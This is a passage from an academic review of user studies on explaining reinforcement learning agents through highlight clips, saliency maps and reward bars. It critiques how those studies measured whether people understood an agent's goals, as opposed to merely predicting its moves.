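The bars nearly show the answer. The researchers asked which source of reward the agent cared about more, and the chart had a labelled bar for each source. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Participants could answer by reading off the tallest bar in five pictures, without working out anything from the agent's behaviour. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. This doesn't count against using bars just to tell people an agent's priorities. But the experiment doesn't show that the bars helped people understand why the agent made a particular move, because the researchers didn't ask them that.

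Participants without bars watched videos, while those with bars saw still pictures, because the researchers thought that bars would be hard to follow in a moving image. A group that saw the same stills without bars would have separated the effect of the bars from the effect of using stills. People can learn less about a strategy from a still than from a video, so the bars may have helped more than the results suggest. But a still focuses attention on the moment of decision, which may itself be useful.

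The instructions gave participants a lot of help. They listed the four sources of Pacman's score and explained that different players might weigh them differently, so participants knew from the start that the true priority was on a short list. Someone watching an unfamiliar agent usually won't have such a list. The instructions also explained what to conclude from a clip of Pacman going to a power pill and back. One participant later justified an answer by writing that "the pacman would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around", which is almost exactly the clue in the instructions. The participant may have been right, but we can't tell whether they would have made the inference without the example.

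Groups that gave more accurate answers weren't consistently more confident or satisfied. In the car study, average confidence and satisfaction were above the midpoint of the scale in every group, and the groups with bars scored no higher than the others on either measure, even though their answers were better. In the Pacman study, satisfaction averaged between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in the three groups that had bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both, and 4.93 in the group with random clips. People were about as satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS videos as with bars, although the bars led to significantly better answers.

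These are group averages, so they don't show whether individual participants were more confident when they were right. That would matter to a viewer deciding whether to trust her own judgement.

### Highlighting what the agent looks at

Septon and colleagues chose bars partly because an earlier attempt to add information to clips had disappointing results. In that study, published in 2021, Huber and colleagues overlaid videos of Pacman with saliency maps, which marked in green the parts of the screen that influenced the player's decisions.

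To make a map, their program starts from the Q-value of an action and works backwards through the neural network. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the Q-value among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and two earlier units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. It repeats this until every pixel has a share. Huber and colleagues used a version that follows only the largest contribution through most of the layers that process the image, so the map highlights a smaller area.

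The researchers trained three Pacman players. The regular one learned from the ordinary game score, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and a third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They divided 133 participants into four groups, who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips or random ones, with or without saliency maps. After watching each player, participants described its strategy and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. The options were Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries.

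Before the study, two of the researchers who had trained the players decided how to score these answers. For the player trained on power pills, participants gained a point for choosing power pills and a point for choosing Pacman, and lost a point for anything else. Without maps, participants' total scores across the three players averaged 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 1.5 with random clips. With maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73. The choice of clips made a significant difference, but adding maps did not.

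It is hard to tell from these scores how well participants understood the players' goals. Huber and colleagues counted Pacman as a correct answer for every player because all three networks relied on his position for information. Someone who chose only Pacman each time would have scored 3, more than the average in any group, without knowing what the players were after. But the researchers also counted how often participants picked the objects connected with a player's goal, and the groups with HIGHLIGHTS clips did better here too. This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of clips affects whether people recognise a goal.

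The written descriptions gave participants more freedom. An independent coder identified the ideas in each one, and the researchers scored those ideas against descriptions they had prepared in advance. For example, the coder recorded three ideas when a participant wrote that Pacman mainly avoided ghosts while eating normal pills and was never seen chasing blue ghosts. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, those with maps scored 2.13 on average and those without scored 1.50, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088). Most of the difference came from participants who correctly noticed that the player paid attention mainly to its immediate surroundings, which describes what the player looked at rather than its goal.

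The way participants explained their answers raises another doubt. The group that saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without maps gave the most unjustified explanations, an average of 0.66 per person, compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group. Yet this group chose the right objects much more often than people who saw random clips, and was slightly more confident than the other groups. Good clips may give people a correct impression that they can't put into words, or some of these participants may have been lucky. Huber and colleagues didn't treat this as a firm finding, and it didn't recur when the participants compared players.

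Some participants in pilot studies also misread the maps. They thought that a player whose attention was spread over the screen was good because it seemed to take more into account, when in fact it had not yet learned what was important. Huber and colleagues also tested the maps by replacing parts of the trained network with random numbers. The maps did depend on what the network had learned, but they hardly varied with the action they were supposed to explain, so a viewer couldn't use them to work out why Pacman turned left instead of right.

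### The factor behind a piece of advice

Van der Waa and colleagues experimented with a much simpler system, an imaginary assistant that advised people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The researchers wrote its rules themselves, so they knew exactly how it worked. For example, it advised a lower dose if the patient planned to drink more than one unit of alcohol, and a higher dose if she had slept for less than six hours. Six of the nine possible factors affected the advice, and the other three, such as the patient's mood, did not.

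In the first experiment, 45 people without diabetes imagined they were patients. They each saw 18 situations described by three factors, along with the assistant's advice. One group also received rules as explanations, another received examples, and the third received no explanation. For each of 30 new situations, the participants then predicted the advice and picked the factor they thought would decide it.

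The researchers illustrate the two kinds of explanation with a case where the assistant advises a lower dose at 8 degrees. A rule-based explanation might be that the assistant advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. An example-based explanation would describe a similar day at 7 degrees, when the same advice was correct, and a day at 31 degrees, when a normal dose was correct. The patient can tell from the examples only that the advice changes somewhere between 8 and 31 degrees.

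These examples were more helpful than clips of Pacman in that they mentioned only the temperature, so the patient didn't have to work out which factor mattered. A viewer of a Pacman clip sees the ghosts, the pills and the maze all at once, and isn't told which of them affected the move.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but they don't report such a benefit for examples. They measured how well participants named the deciding factor and predicted the advice, and how well they felt they understood the system, so the conclusion isn't only about reasons. Each group had only about 15 people, too few to detect small differences reliably.

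A second experiment, with 45 other people, tested what happened when the assistant was sometimes wrong. For example, a higher dose was correct above 26 degrees, but the assistant recommended one only above 31, so it gave bad advice at 28 degrees. While learning, participants found out after each decision whether they had been right, and the assistant was wrong in 6 of the 18 situations. Both rules and examples still seemed to persuade people to follow its advice when it was incorrect, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this is because both kinds of explanation concerned only a single decision and did not give the rationale behind the rules.

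The examples in this experiment were cases where the advice had turned out to be correct, and the researchers had expected them to make people trust it more. Showing people clips of an agent doing well carries a risk, because they may take the clips as a reason to rely on the agent whether or not they have learned anything about why it acted.

### Working out goals in a maze

People work out one another's goals all the time, so we might expect them to do better than they did with Pacman. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes a common model of how they do this, called inverse planning. In this model, observers assume that people usually choose actions likely to achieve their goals, given what they believe. Observers imagine what someone with each possible goal would do, and favour the goals that would have led to the behaviour they saw. Even a single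 action can change their estimate of the goal.

In 2009, cognitive scientists at MIT published a test of this model in simple mazes. They showed 16 people a small circle moving across a grid with a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The animation stopped before the circle reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the results of a Bayesian model, which updates the odds of each goal as in the earlier CoinRun calculation.

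Participants took into account what the circle could have done instead. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shorter route to B. If the circle went round the wall anyway, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the circle's most recent steps led towards both. They seem to have reasoned that a circle heading for B would have used the gap. Viewers of policy summaries need to make this kind of inference, and participants made it without any training.

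The version of the model that fitted best allowed the circle to change its goal on the way. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, but a much simpler rule, that the circle was probably going wherever it had just moved towards, achieved 0.96. The difference was statistically significant, but it came mainly from a few animations that the researchers had designed to separate the two, such as those with a gap in the wall. In most of the animations, we can't tell whether people are reasoning about alternatives or just following the direction of movement. A viewer who applied the simpler rule to Pacman would think that a player on his way to hunt ghosts wanted the power pill in front of him.

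Another experiment, with 23 people, tested when observers think an agent wants to visit somewhere on the way to its final destination. Participants saw up to four routes, then judged which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting point. They became more convinced that it wanted to pass through a place if it made a long detour to get there, and if it did so from several starting points. They were not convinced if a wall could explain the detour. This suggests that a developer could help viewers distinguish means from ends by showing several clips in which the agent goes out of its way. For example, clips in which Pacman makes a detour to eat a power pill and then ignores the blue ghosts would be better evidence that he wants the pill than clips in which the pill lies on his route.

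### Agreeing with a model and being right

A close match with a Bayesian model doesn't show that people's conclusions are true. The researchers told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, that each was moving towards a goal, and that they couldn't go through walls. The model was built on similar assumptions and used the same three goals, so its conclusions and people's could match perfectly and still be wrong. Both would be wrong about the CoinRun agent, for example, if neither allowed for the possibility that it simply keeps moving right.

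Still, the maze experiments measured whether people's conclusions followed from the evidence, given certain assumptions, whereas Septon and colleagues' Pacman study measured whether people were right. A valid inference requires both. Many of the maze animations stopped when the path was still equally consistent with two goals. A participant who confidently picked one of them might have been right about where the circle would end up, but the evidence didn't support her confidence. Participants could express this uncertainty in their ratings, and the researchers used a model to estimate how uncertain they should have been. Pacman participants could also rate their confidence, but the researchers had no estimate of how much confidence the clips justified.

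*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* comes closer to testing both together. Participants played a game in which they had to earn rewards while avoiding computer-controlled predators. They could infer how much weight a predator gave to different features of the environment just by watching it. A model that combined Bayesian inference with knowledge of the environment explained how they did so. The paper notes that people learned more than what the agent usually did, which should help them predict its behaviour in new surroundings.

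This is good evidence that people can sometimes recover an artificial agent's priorities from its behaviour alone. But the result came from a game in which people had to interact with the agents, and it may not carry over to someone who watches five clips chosen by an algorithm. Priorities are also easier to infer when the agent plans sensibly according to them, as the model assumes, and a neural network trained on screen pixels may not do so.

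### Deciding which answer is correct

Researchers can't score people's answers without first deciding what an agent's priorities were, and for trained agents that is open to dispute. Septon and colleagues seem to have used different standards in their two studies. For the cars, they judged priorities by the size of the rewards, so Fast and Furious prioritised speed because it earned 8 points for speeding up and only 5 for changing lanes. For the Pacman player with equal weights, they decided that the top priority was normal pills, because the player concentrated on them in practice. The top priority would have been blue ghosts under the standard used for the cars, because they were worth at least 20 points each.

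Each standard makes sense, but they answer different questions. Suppose that on a typical stretch of road, Fast and Furious speeds up once and changes lanes twice, earning 8 points from speed and 10 from lane changes. The car prefers one increase in speed to one lane change, but it gets more of its total reward from changing lanes. A participant asked which it "cares about more" could reasonably give either answer. The bars show expected totals, so someone who read them correctly might have chosen lane changes and been marked wrong. We don't know whether this happened, but it is one possible reason why so many people who saw the bars were wrong about this car.

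The means an agent uses to reach its goal cause a similar difficulty. A player that eats power pills only to catch ghosts does want the pills in a sense. Viewers who say it cares about the pills have noticed something real about its behaviour, but they will be marked wrong for misjudging their importance relative to the ghosts.

Huber and colleagues wrote that it isn't yet possible to obtain the truth about an agent's reasoning, so they trained agents with different rewards as an approximation. Their results gave them some reason to doubt this approximation, since the saliency maps didn't help people tell the agents' goals apart. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks weren't paying direct attention to the objects they were rewarded for. An agent trained to eat power pills might find them without looking at them as a person would.

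An answer key based on rewards would mark "it wants the coin" as correct and "it keeps moving right" as wrong in a questionnaire about CoinRun, so participants could get a perfect score by making the mistake the experiment was supposed to detect.

Researchers can avoid this by using a system whose rules they wrote themselves. Alcohol was the insulin assistant's reason for advising a lower dose if and only if the rule about alcohol had produced the advice, so nobody could dispute which factor was decisive. But such a system is much simpler than a trained neural network. People who can identify which of six rules was responsible may not be able to identify the priorities of a network that has no explicit rules.

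Another way is to test the answer key before using it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) proposed something like this for saliency maps, which researchers often used to explain agents although it was unclear whether the explanations were useful. It set out a method for checking the conclusions by intervening. Researchers could test an agent's supposed priorities in the same way. If they think a Pacman player eats power pills only to hunt ghosts, they can remove the ghosts and see whether it still goes out of its way for the pills. Septon and colleagues based their key on Q-values and actions from ordinary games, where the ghosts were always present. In such games, valuing power pills and valuing ghosts can lead to much the same behaviour, so the researchers faced a version of the problem they had set their participants.

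## Experiments that measured prediction or choice instead

Most user studies that show people clips of an agent ask them to predict its actions or to choose between agents. Researchers can check the answers against the agent's actual play without having to decide what its goal was. These questions are also useful in practice, since someone who works beside a robot needs to know what it will do. Some researchers hoped that good predictions would show that people had understood the agent's goals.

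### From goals to predictions

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, gave the clearest argument for a link between understanding a robot's objective and predicting its behaviour. They describe a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that this car values safety much more than efficiency will expect this, while other passengers may be frightened. Huang and colleagues concluded that people can anticipate what a robot will do in new situations if they understand its objective, meaning its reward function. An implicit sense of the trade-offs the robot makes is enough, even if people can't write the function down.

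This is a reasonable defence of prediction tests. A viewer may understand an agent's priorities without being able to put them into words, and asking her about the agent's reasons would then underestimate her understanding. But the argument is only that people who understand the objective will predict well. To infer understanding from good predictions, we would also have to know that people had no other way of predicting.

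Huang and colleagues chose examples of driving to suit different models of how a viewer reasons, then tested whether people could anticipate the car in new situations. One model assumes a perfect reasoner, who rules out every objective under which the car's route wasn't the best available. Others assume a less strict viewer. Some of these multiply an objective's probability by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the car's route and the best route under that objective, and a higher λ means a stricter viewer. If λ is 1, the factor is 0.61 for an objective at a distance of 0.5 and 0.05 for one at a distance of 3.

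Examples chosen for one of the forgiving models led to significantly better predictions than examples chosen for the perfect reasoner. Predictions were best when the examples also covered every type of manoeuvre, so that people saw the car both cut in front of another vehicle and brake to merge behind one. Someone who predicts by resemblance would need to see both, while someone who had worked out how the car weighs safety against speed might not. Huang and colleagues called for better models of how people extrapolate from examples.

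### Predicting treatments and moves

Lage and colleagues asked people how they made their predictions. They recruited 147 participants through Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of two settings. In each setting, some saw a summary designed for a learner who infers rewards, and the others saw one designed for an imitator, who relies on similarity.

The first setting was the HIV treatment simulator. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood markers so that medical knowledge wouldn't affect the answers. Participants saw each patient's condition as a chart with six coloured bars. The agent could give either of two drugs, both or neither, and the summary showed its choice in 12 cases.

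The second setting was a 9 × 9 grid of tiles in five colours, which were worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points to the agent. On each tile, the agent could move in one of four directions or stop. Participants saw the whole grid, with the agent's action marked on 24 tiles, and read in the instructions that the agent navigated only by colour.

After a quiz and three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine new situations and then explained how they had decided. One researcher sorted these explanations by the kind of reasoning they described, and a second checked the sorting.

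The table compares the share of correct predictions with the results of the two kinds of simulated learner on the same nine questions.

| Setting and summary | People | Simulated imitator | Simulated learner that infers rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, summary for imitators | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| HIV, summary for inferring rewards | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Grid, summary for imitators | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
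| Grid, summary for inferring rewards | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the HIV setting, 78% of participants said they looked for similar cases. A typical answer was "I tried to match the blood test to the examples." Only one answer suggested reasoning from a goal, and it was mostly about which bars treatment A raised or lowered. The scores fit these accounts. People did significantly better with the summary for imitators, and with the other summary they scored 0.33, the same as the simulated imitator.

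So most of these participants predicted the agent's treatments without knowing what it was trying to achieve, and many did better than chance. The simulated imitator, which has no concept of a goal, was given the same 12 cases and correctly predicted 89% of the agent's treatments in all the remaining ones, so accuracy on a test like this can't show that anyone has inferred a reason.

The disguise probably made it harder to look for a goal. One participant was "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)", and without knowing that, nobody could tell whether the agent was trying to raise or lower a value. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on similarity when a subject is unfamiliar. This would matter for real uses of clips, because unfamiliar subjects are often the ones people most need explained.

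### Did looking for a goal help?

In the grid, by contrast, the two summaries led to almost identical scores, but participants differed in how they reasoned. About 27% described working towards a goal, 15% described matching, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The 20 people who described a goal predicted 66% of the moves correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described matching, a highly significant difference. The overall averages imply that the people who gave vague answers also scored about 27%. Much of the success in this setting therefore came from a small group that had noticed the agent's goal.

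These 20 people were mostly right about the goal as well. Sixteen mentioned blue tiles, and several had noticed that the agent stopped there. An agent that stops for good on a tile keeps collecting its points. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Lage and colleagues used, this is worth 20 times the tile's value, or 2,000 for a tile worth 100 and 200 for a tile worth 10. The agent would prefer the worse tile only if the better one were at least about 45 steps further away (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.1), and no two tiles in the grid are more than 16 steps apart. So the tiles where the agent stopped were almost certainly the ones worth 100.

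This is good evidence that some people can work out a simple goal from examples. The conditions were easier than in the Pacman experiments, because participants could see the whole grid, including every route the agent did not take, and a mark showed where the agent stopped.

Participants who looked for a goal may have predicted better for some other reason, since nobody assigned them to look for one. For example, more careful people might be more likely both to notice the blue tiles and to answer the questions correctly. An experiment that told a random half of the participants to look for a goal could rule this out.

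Another problem is that participants described their reasoning only after they had made their predictions. Someone who had made sense of the arrows could easily write that the agent wanted to reach blue, while someone who had struggled might write "I completely guessed" even if she had started by looking for a goal. The researchers would then have missed participants who looked for a goal but didn't find one.

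The comparison also understates how well matching can work. The simulated imitator scored 0.78 in the grid with the summary designed for it, and most of the participants who described matching saw that summary. The imitator compared tiles by their own colour and the colours of their neighbours. Some participants compared only the tile's own colour, which is a weak guide to direction, and others copied the most common direction of the nearby arrows. Participants who described matching may have scored low because they compared the wrong things.

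Knowing the goal did not guarantee correct predictions either. The simulated learner that inferred rewards answered every question correctly with its own summary, while people who described a goal got a third wrong. Many of them wrote that the agent takes the shortest path to blue, leaving out the tiles where it loses 100 points. A participant who had worked out the agent's goal but not which tiles it avoided would sometimes predict a path straight through one of them.

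Other participants settled on a wrong reason. Some thought the agent was "trying to get to the center of the screen", even though the instructions had ruled this out. If several of the blue tiles were near the centre, participants who believed this would still have made some correct predictions.

### Choosing the better agent

In the first experiments on highlights, Amir and Amir asked participants to choose which of two Pacman players should play on their behalf. People picked the better player significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first few stretches of a game, which is roughly what someone short of time would see. The more varied clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their choices further. The players differed in how long they had trained, so a participant could choose well just by noticing which one escaped the ghosts.

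*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), by Sandy Huang and co-workers, tested whether people trust an agent more appropriately after seeing the few moments in which its choice of action mattered. As Sequeira and Gervasio describe the study, participants saw such moments for two agents playing the video game Pong, one of which had trained for much longer. They then said whether they trusted each agent and whether they would take over from it in a series of situations. Seeing the critical moments led to more appropriate trust. But people can decide when to take over by recognising where the agent is likely to fail, without knowing whether it fails because of its goal or because of what it can't see.

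Sequeira and Gervasio tested people's judgements of their frogs' abilities and found that clips of only good moments, or only bad ones, could give viewers false expectations. People can see fairly directly how well an agent plays, so a one-sided selection that misleads them about that is likely to mislead them at least as much about the agent's reasons.

Amitai and Amir found signs that people think about an agent's state of mind when choosing between agents. They asked 74 people to pick the better agent in each pair from three that played Frogger. The expert agent scored 110,000 on average, one with limited vision scored 55,000, and one with half the training scored 50,000. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other saw clips of moments when the two agents chose different actions.

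People who watched the HIGHLIGHTS videos often failed to pick the expert, although it scored about twice as much as either of the other agents. Some explained that the expert seemed "very indecisive", while the less trained frog seemed "to have a plan". Amitai and Amir suspect that this was due to a single clip in which the expert leaps between logs as if it couldn't decide, but they didn't test this by removing the clip.

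If they are right, one of the five clips led people to attribute a character trait to the frog, and this judgement then influenced their choice. Leaping between logs could have other explanations. For example, the frog might be holding its position while it waits for a gap, which would make the leaping part of a plan. Participants who called the frog indecisive had in effect chosen one explanation, although the clip can't show which is correct.

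The participants who saw the disagreements did significantly better in all three comparisons. One of them preferred a frog because it was "pushing ahead further". This is a sound reason for choosing a player, but it doesn't explain why the frog pushed ahead. If a questionnaire recorded only the choice, this participant would get the same mark as someone who picked the same frog because they thought it was following a plan it didn't have.

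### Judging whether an agent has improved

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how participants chose between two versions of one agent. The agent moved around a grid with blue, green and red balls and patches of lava. Participants knew that it gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for touching lava and 0.1 for every step.

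In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then offered them a new version of the agent, which it picked from six agents trained earlier with different preferences rather than training one on the corrections. It picked the one that agreed best with what the participant had asked for so far. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. Except in a control group, they saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which one to keep.

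The researchers analysed the answers of 280 people. One group compared the two versions on the board where they had made their corrections, a second on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. To decide which version was really better, the researchers averaged each version's scores over 18 boards.

When the new version was worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Solomon and colleagues conclude that participants often assumed that their feedback had helped. This is plausible, but the choice of board may also have contributed. In the control group, which accepted every update automatically, the new version did better on the original board in 74% of cases but across all the boards in only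 65%. Some updates therefore helped on the board that participants saw but did harm elsewhere, so a participant who judged such an update carefully would still have been wrong.

People's impressions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they judged the agent. People who saw the original board agreed most strongly that the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, but they were worse at judging whether the change was an improvement in general. Overall satisfaction was about the same in the three groups that saw demonstrations.

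The six agents had been trained with different priorities, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava, but the researchers asked participants only whether the agent had improved, not how its priorities had changed. A participant could reject an update because the new version lost points, without noticing that it had lost its aversion to lava. If people so readily assume that their corrections have worked, they may also assume that the agent has learned the reason for them. Someone who steers the agent away from lava three times might believe that it now avoids lava, when the system has only picked a version that happened to turn at those three places.

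### Questions that come close to the reason

Two of these projects also asked about something like priorities. In a second experiment, Amitai and Amir showed 45 people simulated cars and asked which traits were more dominant in the cars they compared. One car earned rewards for speed and for keeping clear of the vehicle in front, another for keeping its distance from all nearby vehicles, and a third for speed and for driving in the right-most lane, at the bottom of the screen. The researchers used these rewards to determine the correct answers.

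Every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the car that kept its distance happened to show it in the bottom lane. Participants did badly on one of the questions about this car, and Amitai and Amir attribute this to those clips. The clips left out the occasions when the car kept its distance in other lanes. A viewer could therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that it liked the bottom lane, especially since the other car in the comparison did earn rewards for driving there.

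The clips of disagreements caused a similar mistake. In some of them, the car rewarded for keeping clear of the vehicle ahead drove fast because its lane was empty, which made it look less considerate than its rival. In both cases, behaviour caused by chance surroundings looked like a preference, and neither rule for choosing clips could prevent this. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary.

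Qian and colleagues tested their personalised summaries in person on 30 students. Half saw examples chosen for them based on their earlier predictions, and the rest saw standard ones. In one task, a robot moved through a room to the closest odd-numbered door. In the other, it performed up to four rescue jobs in a fixed order: putting out a fire, removing debris, delivering a first-aid kit and collecting medicine. Partway through, the students learned that an update might have changed the robot's behaviour, and they had to work out the new behaviour from six examples.

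The students then predicted the robot's actions and ranked its objectives by priority. They also had to delete false objectives from the list. On the ranking questions about the doors, students with personalised examples scored 86% and the others scored 71%. For the rescue jobs, the scores were 88% and 77%. The students with personalised examples also did better on the predictions.

These are high scores for questions about priorities. The researchers had specified the robot's behaviour themselves, so there was little doubt about the right answers, and the priorities were easy to see. If a robot always goes to the fire first and then to the debris, a viewer can rank its priorities correctly by writing down the order of events. The order of events wouldn't show a preference for blue ghosts over power pills, because a player has to eat a power pill before it can eat a blue ghost, whichever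 it prefers.

This was the only one of these experiments in which the same people both predicted the robot's actions and ranked its priorities, so it could have shown whether people who understood the priorities also predicted the actions well. Qian and colleagues compare the two groups on each type of question, which doesn't show whether the same people did well on both.

### Several robots at once

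With several agents, even what happens is hard to follow. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarised teams of robots that act independently, each seeing only its own surroundings. It replaced clips with a table of which robots do which jobs and a list of rules about the order. The table covered the three most common plans in 100 runs and gave the frequency of each.

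Twenty people answered six questions with this summary and six with a more conventional one, which had a separate flowchart for each robot. The questions were about which robots could do a job, which were most likely to do it, and whether one job always had to come before another. On average, people got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts.

With the frequencies, the viewer no longer has to guess how typical a plan is, as they would with clips. But they still can't tell from the plan why the robots follow it. Suppose the robots always put out a fire before they reach a victim. The fire may be blocking the way, or the robots may have been rewarded more in training for putting out fires than for reaching victims. A complete record of who did what in which order would look the same in either case. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test the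 robots with a fire that isn't in the way.

A second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions such as why certain robots don't do a job (for example, because another job may have to be finished first). People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with these answers than with a simpler version. Boggess and colleagues derive the answers from the conditions under which the robots did the job in earlier runs, so the answers describe when the job gets done but not what the robots gain by doing it.

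In each of these studies, people could answer the main questions without knowing the agent's reason:

| Study | People | Question | A way to answer without knowing the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues, HIV | 72 | Which treatment will the agent choose? | Find a patient with similar results |
| Lage and colleagues, grid | 75 | Which way will the agent move? | Compare tiles with similar surroundings |
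| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | 74 | Which frog plays better? | See which one gets further |
| Solomon and colleagues | 280 | Is the new version better? | See which version collects more points |
| Qian and colleagues | 30 | What will the robot do, and what are its priorities? | Note the order in which it does its jobs |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | 20 | Which robots do which jobs, and in what order? | Read the table and the rules |

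### Correct predictions with the wrong reason

A viewer may be wrong about why an agent acted, for example by thinking that the CoinRun agent wants the coin. Her score on a prediction test then depends on how often her explanation and the true one lead to the same action.

In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues used a program that estimates what a viewer believes by comparing her predictions of the robot's actions with a list of candidate policies. The list for the robot and the doors had 32 candidates, each with a different set of doors that the robot might go to. The list for the rescue robot had 24, one for each possible order of the four jobs.

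The researchers told 33 people the robot's goal so that the researchers would know what each person believed. They then checked whether the program could work out that belief from 12 predictions. In the rescue task, the program identified the right policy for 12 people and a very similar one for another 7. In the door task, it identified the right policy for only 2 people and the most similar one for another 12.

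A perfect score on a 12-question prediction test would be weak evidence that a viewer had the right reason, because the most similar policies nearly always chose the same action as the true ones. In the door task, the two policies agreed in 96.47% of the 400 possible situations, so they differed in only about 14. A viewer who believed in the wrong set of doors, but otherwise knew exactly how the robot moved, would have a 65% chance of answering 12 randomly drawn questions without a mistake (0.9647¹² ≈ 0.65). In the rescue task, where the agreement was 95.81%, a viewer who made the same kind of error would have a 60% chance.

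A researcher can improve the test by asking about situations where the rival reasons lead to different actions. In the door task, these are the 14 or so situations in which the two policies differ. The program used by Qian and colleagues looks for informative questions, but it still had limited success, partly because people's answers often didn't match the goal they had been given. The researcher also has to think of the rival reason beforehand. If the agent's route to blue had led towards the centre of the screen each time, none of the nine questions in the grid would have identified the participants who thought the agent was heading for the centre.

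### The right reason with poor predictions

The researchers told the same 33 people that the robot "will go to the closest door but avoid door 4", or in which order it would do its rescue jobs. They did not need to infer anything from clips, yet on average they predicted only 5.97 of 12 actions correctly in the door task and 9.09 of 12 in the rescue task. Guessing among the five possible actions would give 2.4 correct on average.

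Knowing the robot's goal isn't always enough to predict its next move. The rescue robot always moves right before it moves up if it has to do both, but someone who knows only that it is heading for a fire above and to the right of it can't tell which move comes first. If six of the 12 questions involved such a choice between two equally good moves, a person who understood the goal perfectly and guessed between them would average 9 correct answers. The door task demands more, because the robot also has to turn, enter each door from a particular side and face forwards as it does so. Lage and colleagues avoided ties between moves in their grid by leaving out tiles on which two or more moves were equally good.

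Someone who knew that the HIV agent was trying to keep a patient healthy still couldn't predict its prescriptions without knowing what the drugs do. So a low score on a prediction test can mean that a viewer has misunderstood the agent's goal, or that she doesn't know its habits, abilities or surroundings.

Qian and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of the mistakes, which is that online participants may not have paid attention. Participants who were told the goal may have forgotten it or not applied it to every question. The researchers could have checked whether they remembered it by asking them at the end what the robot was trying to do. They conclude that a description of the goal isn't enough and that people need to see examples. But every participant in this preliminary study received the description, and nobody made the same predictions without it. The study therefore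 can't show how much knowing the goal helped, or whether clips would have helped these participants more.

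## What is left to the viewer, and what changes when the reason is stated

In that preliminary study, the researchers told participants what the robot was trying to do. Viewers who see only clips have to work out the reason themselves, which takes several kinds of work, and they can do only one of them just by watching the clips.

### The viewer's work

Admoni and colleagues trained an agent to find a key in a small room and unlock a door with it. The agent could see only a patch of 3 × 3 squares. A viewer who doesn't know this might watch clips in which the agent walks forward until it meets a wall, turns right, and carries on until it comes across the key.

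The viewer has to notice that the agent keeps turning right at walls. Clips suit this task, though she may also notice a coincidence, such as a key that happens to lie near a corner each time.

To explain why the agent follows the walls to the key, the viewer has to imagine the direct route, which the clips don't show. An agent that could see the key from across the room would probably walk straight to it, so the detour is a clue that this agent can't.

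The viewer also has to think of other possible reasons for the behaviour, with no hint on the screen that there is more than one. The agent may be short-sighted, searching the room systematically, or turning right everywhere because that usually worked in training.

Then she has to allow for how somebody chose the clips. This agent's games last 44 steps on average, compared with 20 for an agent with a wider view. If a developer picked moments close to the key or the door, the clips will leave out most of the wandering. The economics experiments on incomplete evidence suggest that she may not consider what is missing.

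Finally, the viewer has to recognise when the clips can't settle the question. If the key was behind the agent in every clip, even a far-sighted agent would have missed it, so she has no grounds for blaming the agent's eyesight. The questionnaire in the Pacman study by Septon and colleagues didn't let participants give this kind of answer. They could say that a player cared about two things equally, but not that the clips left the matter open, and they could express doubt only by giving a low confidence rating.

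All of this except noticing the pattern depends on knowledge that the developer is more likely to have than the viewer. The developer knows how far the agent can see, what it was rewarded for and what happened in the other recordings.

### Who answers for a wrong conclusion

Suppose a warehouse robot stops for anything reflective. A manager watches five clips in which it stops in front of people, all of whom are wearing reflective vests. She concludes that it stops because it recognises people, and buys it. The robot later fails to stop for a visitor without a vest, who gets hurt. The supplier can truthfully reply that every clip was genuine and that nobody claimed the robot could recognise people.

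This defence is weak if the supplier knew about the vests, because the supplier chose clips likely to create a false belief. The defence isn't much better if the supplier didn't know. By offering the clips as an explanation, the supplier implied that someone could learn from them why the robot stops, and it was better placed than the manager to check this.

The manager bears more of the responsibility if the supplier told her that everyone in the recordings wore a vest and that nobody had tested the robot without one, because she then had what she needed to see the gap. A general warning that clips may not be representative would shift much less responsibility to her, since she still wouldn't know what to look for.

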